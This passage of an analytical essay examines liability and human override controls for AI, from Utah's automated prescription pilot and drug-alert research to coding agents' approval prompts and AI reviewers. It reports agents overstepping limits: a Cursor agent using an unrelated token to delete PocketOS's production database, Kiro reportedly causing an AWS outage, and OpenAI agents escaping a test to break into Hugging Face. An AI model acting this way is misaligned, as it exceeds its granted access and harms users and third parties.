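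Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription refill pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The state refused, answering in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. That argument will no longer apply in the pilot's next phase. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, but the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

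Doctors may not have reviewed renewals very thoroughly before AI arrived. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinics often put renewals in a queue for a covering clinician, who approves them after little individual review. A chatbot that asks every patient about bleeding might catch more problems than a doctor going through 80 requests at lunch. State officials say that reviewing clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). But automation bias could account for some of that agreement if the reviewers see the AI's answer before deciding.

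### Who answers for an AI prescription

Doctors are normally responsible for what they sign. Under Utah's contract, however, the state's licensing division won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the "named prescriber" on an AI renewal if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. So a doctor's name can appear on a prescription the doctor never saw. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, at least for professional discipline, because the state protects the person who is only nominally in control.

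The contract leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic used its terms of service to try to limit what they could win. It wrote that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the same time, Doctronic told Fortune that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, and that this insurance held the system to the same legal standards as a doctor.

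In May 2026 Utah's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. A later state presentation lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. The office also wanted to drop the heart drug flecainide from the pilot and have the AI ask about bleeding before renewing blood thinners, referring any worrying answer to a doctor. The office proposed these useful controls after doctors and pharmacists had complained, although no court had ruled against the company.

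Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor whom Utah lists as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't settled whether the company takes on the doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one had brought them the question. Federal law is also unsettled. A state can't waive it, and the Cures Act exemption is for software that advises professionals. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

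### The doctor as a learned intermediary

When a patient sues a prescription drug maker for failing to warn of a danger, American courts usually ask whether the maker warned the doctor. Under this rule, called the learned intermediary rule, a maker that adequately warned the doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient too, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The rule also covers many medical devices.

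A software developer could likewise argue that it had done its duty if its program warned a doctor that two drugs might interact and she prescribed them anyway. The argument is weaker if the warning was unclear, and it may not defeat a claim that the screen was badly designed. It hardly works for IDx-DR or a fully automated Doctronic renewal, because there is no doctor to weigh the warning. Courts have had few chances to apply the rule to AI.

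Medical boards also hold the doctor responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in April 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be able to give reasons for following them as well as for rejecting them. This discourages doctors from accepting advice blindly. The boards can discipline a doctor for clicking through 200 recommendations in an afternoon, but they don't license software developers, so they can't make a developer send fewer.

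### Drug-safety alerts

The longest record of how doctors use such a control comes from prescribing software, which has warned about allergies and drug interactions for decades. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert.

Doctors usually override drug-safety alerts. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing in Boston, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts, and that about half of the overrides they examined were appropriate. Doctors who have dismissed many pointless alerts are more likely to dismiss an important one.

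Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues argued in 2011 that fear of liability helps explain the excess of alerts. If a vendor removes an alert and a patient is harmed by the drug interaction it warned about, the patient's lawyer can point to the missing warning. If the vendor keeps the alert, the doctor who dismissed it looks responsible. The harm from excessive alerts is spread over thousands of prescriptions, and no patient can easily trace an injury to it. The learned intermediary rule makes extra warnings even more attractive, since they cost the vendor almost nothing.

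Kesselheim and colleagues also concluded that the fear was exaggerated, and that vendors could offer fewer, better-chosen alerts without a high risk of litigation. If they are right, designers' beliefs about liability can matter more than what courts would do. But this was a legal analysis, and vendors may have other reasons for keeping alerts. For example, a hospital comparing two products might prefer the one that checks for more interactions.

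Doctors accepted more alerts when the software was more selective about interrupting them. In 2006 Nidhi Shah and colleagues described 31 medical practices around Boston where only the more serious alerts, 29% of the total, interrupted doctors. Doctors accepted 67% of those. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues later compared two hospitals, one of which ranked its interaction alerts by severity. Doctors there accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, but they had little choice because the software didn't let them continue with the order. Neither study showed that fewer patients came to harm.

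Blocking a doctor's order can also endanger patients. In a trial in Philadelphia, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers still stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. An effective override therefore has to let doctors proceed when the software is wrong.

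### What a recorded reason is for

Many systems prompt doctors to enter a reason when they override an alert. The prompt could protect patients if it makes the doctor think again, or if a pharmacist reads the reason before dispensing the drug. It also creates a record that the software gave a warning and the doctor rejected it.

The menus don't seem designed mainly to make doctors think. Adam Wright and colleagues (2019) found that ten American sites offered 177 different reasons for overriding interaction alerts. One site offered three and another offered 100, and many sites included reasons that had nothing to do with interactions. Twelve reasons accounted for 78% of the overrides. A doctor in a hurry can pick the first plausible reason, and a choice such as "will monitor" could later count against her if nobody monitored the patient.

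A record of overrides can do little by itself to protect a patient, as in a 2013 case at a San Francisco hospital that Robert Wachter describes in *The Digital Doctor*. A doctor meant to order one antibiotic tablet for a 16-year-old boy but entered the dose in the wrong units, and the order became 38½ tablets. The software alerted the doctor and then a pharmacist. Both were used to dismissing alerts and dismissed these too. The hospital could see exactly who had overridden each alert, but a nurse still gave the boy the tablets. He had a seizure but survived.

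A recorded reason is therefore mainly evidence unless someone acts on it. A hospital could send the reasons for the most dangerous overrides to a pharmacist straight away, or use the rest to find and switch off alerts that doctors nearly always reject for good reason. Switching off those alerts would help doctors most, but a vendor worried about lawsuits may be reluctant to allow it.

### How well the four views fit medicine

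Drug-safety alerts are the best evidence for the view that liability produces nominal controls, though not quite in the way its supporters describe. Doctors have the authority to reject a bad order and usually the skill, but the alerts use up their attention. The refill queues that Utah describes also resemble the overloaded review that Froomkin and colleagues predicted, even though the queues arose without AI.

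The evidence supports the removal view less well. IDx-DR's developer took on liability when it left out the doctor, which does not fit a motive of escaping liability. Doctronic tried to limit what it would owe, but it would save money on doctors' time under almost any liability rule. Cost and payment also explain much of the slow spread of autonomous diagnosis, so the view that liability is a minor influence has more support here than it does for the alerts.

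Sepsis Watch and Utah's changes to the Doctronic pilot give some support to the view that well-drawn rules produce working controls, but in both cases the pressure came from regulators who could withhold or withdraw permission. The FDA's 2026 revision offers a better test because it relaxed a condition on what the screen shows without changing malpractice law. If developers who used to show doctors several options start showing only one, the exemption was probably why they had shown the others.

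## What deployers of AI agents did

Developers of AI agents can add or remove an approval prompt in an ordinary update, whereas makers of medical devices often need a regulator's permission before they change what a doctor sees. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used this freedom to let software approve most of the actions that people had previously approved.

### Approval prompts, permission lists and stop buttons

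A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its agent Claude Code by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to go outside it, for example to reach a website. Users can reduce the number of prompts with a permission list of commands the agent may always run. An entry for running a project's tests lets the agent do little without approval, but an entry for every command that begins with "python" lets it do nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

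Browser agents, which fill in forms and buy things online, leave more decisions to the user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that gives the user a plan to review before it starts, asks for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form, and has buttons to take over or stop the task. It may also ask the user to complete a payment personally. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a similar agent that runs on a remote computer and asks before it confirms a booking or pays for something. It keeps working after users switch off their own computers and waits if it needs an answer, so they have much longer to respond than the seconds a driver gets after a takeover request.

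Google's Gemini Spark assistant has separate Stop buttons for browsing and for the whole task. When Spark is using the browser as part of a task, pressing Stop in the side panel ends the browsing, but Spark then works out how to continue and may carry on in a remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box. Someone who pressed the first button and walked away could easily think the task was over. Google tells users that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task".

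In the newer modes of coding agents, a second AI model approves or refuses the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The user can then override a refusal by approving one retry of the action, though the reviewer may refuse it again.

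### Approval rates and the reasons for fewer prompts

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. To test how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command.

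Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the software reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had the authority to refuse and nothing forced them to hurry, but at 5% their review was close to nominal. Approval prompts seem to wear out people's attention much as drug-safety alerts do.

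The testers also caught only six of the 116 commands the software missed, so using both checks would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer about to change her own company's database might look harder. In an earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious about replacing such people. Its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and Anthropic wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, the new mode was "arguably a regression". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

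Users may take an approval request more seriously when it covers more of the agent's work. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give similar figures for OpenAI's own staff. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The software reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three, so a person makes three decisions instead of 720.

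The two companies give nearly the same reasons for the change: prompts slow work down, tired users approve commands without understanding them, and frustrated users turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic adds that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because keener users switched it on first.

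None of these documents gives liability as a reason. A company worried about lawsuits might not say so in a product announcement, but the change is some evidence about its motives. A developer that wanted a person to blame would keep the prompts, because a log of 200 approvals makes the user look responsible for whatever the 200th command did. If the developer's own reviewer approves the command instead, the user has no chance to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up this advantage for speed and, on their figures, safety. But they may not have given up much, since their terms of service hold users responsible anyway.

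### Undoing a mistaken order

Browser agents still ask for confirmation before they buy something, and American contract law gives sellers a reason to want such a step. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent" (a program that acts without a human reviewing each step) can undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. A seller can't remove this right by contract.

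Suppose a customer wants one printer but accidentally orders 11 from a shop's automated system. If the system accepts the order without asking her to confirm it, she can cancel, as long as she tells the shop promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the printers and hasn't used or benefited from them. If the system first shows her "11 printers, $2,200" and asks her to confirm, she loses this right, although she may still have a remedy under the ordinary law of mistake. The Act's official comments cite a confirmation screen as an example of the safeguards the drafters wanted to encourage.

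This override-based rule rewards a particular control, but the reward may be small. If a shop takes 100,000 orders a year, one in 1,000 is a mistake, and each cancellation costs $50, a confirmation screen saves at most $5,000 a year. If the extra click puts off one customer in 1,000 and the shop makes $60 on each order, the screen costs $6,000 in lost sales. The Act also doesn't define how good the chance to correct a mistake must be. A shop could put the quantity in small print at the bottom of a crowded screen and argue that the customer had a chance to notice it.

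Section 10 fits less well when the customer uses her own AI agent to order from the shop. If she asks for one printer and her agent orders 11, she didn't make the mistake, and the agent that did was working for her, so a court could hold her to the order. She might argue that she was dealing with the developer's agent, since the developer runs it, but the drafters were thinking of a person dealing with a seller's machine.

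Little evidence links the Act to the design of real agents. Google's agent pauses for actions such as purchases and social media posts, according to *The new era of browsing*. Section 10 wouldn't normally apply to a social media post, so Google seems to choose these actions because they are hard to take back. OpenAI's agent asks before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, a category that includes contracts but is much broader. Online shops also had checkout pages long before AI agents, and EU law has required sellers since 2000 to let customers correct input errors before ordering. Showing that section 10 mattered would require finding a developer that added a confirmation step on a lawyer's advice about it.

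### Records of what the user authorised

Payment schemes are more openly about responsibility. When Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, it listed accountability for fraudulent or mistaken purchases among the problems it wanted to solve. Under the protocol, the user signs a "mandate", a digital record that others can check for tampering. The mandate covers the exact basket if the user is present, or a set of limits signed in advance if the user wants the agent to buy something later.

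OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month. After the user approves a purchase, the agent receives a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, mainly helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots.

| Scheme | What limits the agent | What the record helps to prove |
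|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol, user present | The basket that the user signed | The user approved these goods at this price |
| Agent Payments Protocol, user absent | Conditions that the user signed earlier | The purchase did or didn't meet the conditions |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token for one seller and a maximum amount | The payment was within the token's limits |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The shop's own rules for approved agents | The visitor was an approved agent |

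Suppose a user signs a mandate for running shoes under $150 and goes to bed. The agent buys a pair for $149 in the wrong size, and the shop doesn't accept returns. The signed mandate helps the shop if it didn't mention a size, but helps the user if it specified size nine and the agent bought size eight. If the user had instead signed the basket itself, the shop could show that the user approved size eight, but not whether the size was easy to see or whether the user had already approved 30 baskets that evening.

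This evidence matters because US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. A purchase isn't unauthorised just because the cardholder regrets it, so a signed mandate could leave the user with a loss that the bank or shop might otherwise have covered. It could also protect a user whose agent exceeded the mandate's limits. A good record therefore makes it easier to divide responsibility, but it gives deployers a reason to improve the confirmation screen only if the people deciding the dispute also ask what the user saw.

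### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame other people.

Suppose an agent that manages a landlord's building turns off the heating in freezing weather, and a burst pipe does $100,000 of damage to a neighbour's shop. The developer can't excuse itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do this. It could argue that the pipe was already cracked and would have burst anyway, or that the landlord was mostly at fault for approving the command when prompted. In California, each defendant at fault is normally liable for the whole of such a financial loss and can then seek a contribution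 from the others. The landlord's approval would therefore matter most when the developer and landlord divided the cost, or if the landlord sued for damage to the building itself.

AB 316 could make approval prompts more valuable to developers, because a company that can't blame the machine could instead blame the person who clicked "approve". The statute doesn't address whether that person must have had a usable chance to intervene, though a court could consider this when dividing fault. But seven months after AB 316 took effect, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most of its individual subscribers. If the law gave Anthropic a reason to keep asking users for approval, other reasons outweighed it.

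### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that those firms relied on. Another company, Railway, hosted the database.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane says an AI agent was doing a routine task in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also made the recent backups unavailable. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the same token could delete anything in the account.

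A person might have prevented the loss at several points:

| Moment | Control that could have helped | What PocketOS had |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the token | A token with fewer powers | Railway offered narrower ones, but its screen didn't make the choice clear |
| Before the agent sent the command | An approval prompt in Cursor | Neither Crane nor Railway reports whether one appeared |
| When Railway received the command | A request for confirmation | None |
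| After the deletion | An undo button | 48 hours for deletions on Railway's website, none for commands sent by software |

An approval prompt might not have helped, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A user could have read every word and still approved it without knowing that the volume held production data. Once the command had been sent, nobody could have done much in nine seconds. An undo button would have been far more useful. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, when more than 47 hours would still have been left to reverse the deletion.

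Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for accepting the deletion command without confirmation. Crane also consulted lawyers. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said the token screen steered people towards granting too much access. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, blamed PocketOS for using Cursor without strict supervision.

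The agent also attracted attention because, when Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. That list doesn't show what caused the deletion, and the agent can't pay for the damage. If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, because it had used the AI. Railway could perhaps still use that defence if PocketOS sued it, since it only received the agent's command. Both companies would probably also rely on their contracts, because much of the harm was lost business.

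Railway recovered the data and changed its system within days. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that deletions ordered by software now take 48 hours to become final, as deletions made on the website already did. No court had ordered the change, but an angry customer's story had spread widely online. Because the feature already existed, extending it probably took little work.

Another deployer made deletion harder. Chandler describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a database in a similar accident with Claude Code. Grigorev admitted he had relied on the agent too much, then added backups, daily backup tests and protection against deletion, none of which requires anyone to watch the agent.

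### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a service that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending was interrupted in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that the company's coding agent Kiro had caused the interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The company told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

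This looks like a moral crumple zone, since Amazon defended its product by pointing to the engineer and to a prompt that was supposed to be there. But Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, along with other safeguards, which suggests it didn't think one careless engineer was the whole problem.

Amazon would bear the cost of the outage either way, so it had little to gain financially from blaming its own employee. But it sells Kiro to other companies, which gave it a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation. It could therefore blame the user in public and still improve its controls internally. Peer review could become another routine click if reviewers approve 97% of requests, but a colleague who isn't trying to finish the same task may be more willing to refuse.

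### How often people stop harmful AI systems

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) covers far more incidents than PocketOS and Amazon, two that attracted publicity. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, using rules Perez fixed in advance. The analysis kept 1,213 of them and found no stop in roughly 80% (about 970).

The models classified what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one. It was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity for physical harms and for agents. PocketOS fits this pattern quite well, because Crane had every right to stop the deletion, but the command took effect at once and could not be undone.

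The 80% isn't the chance that people will fail to stop a dangerous system. If someone stops a system before it does any harm, there may be no incident to record, so a collection of harms will contain too many failures. Using models from two laboratories makes it less likely that one model's quirks decided the result, but both could make the same mistake, especially when a short report doesn't mention whether anyone tried to intervene. Deciding whether a stop would have been possible is even harder because it requires judging something that didn't happen.

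Perez argues that people need more than a stop button. Someone must also have the authority to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and knowledge that others will take seriously. Even a simple button can go unused. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while passengers walked past a marked stop button, and he later died. Agents are harder to stop because several companies control different parts of them. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents they were.

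Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Under the proposal, authorities could also order emergency stops through infrastructure such as cloud services, and supervisors and independent evaluators could demand the evidence they need. Perez also wants backup arrangements that don't depend on AI in case a stop fails. In the PocketOS case, this duty might have applied to Cursor, which ran the agent, to Anthropic, which supplied the model, and to Railway, which held the data and alone could have given PocketOS two days to react.

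The duty would also stop companies from avoiding liability by leaving out the stop button. But three companies could then each assume that another would act, as the passengers at the station may have done, so the law would have to decide which should act first.
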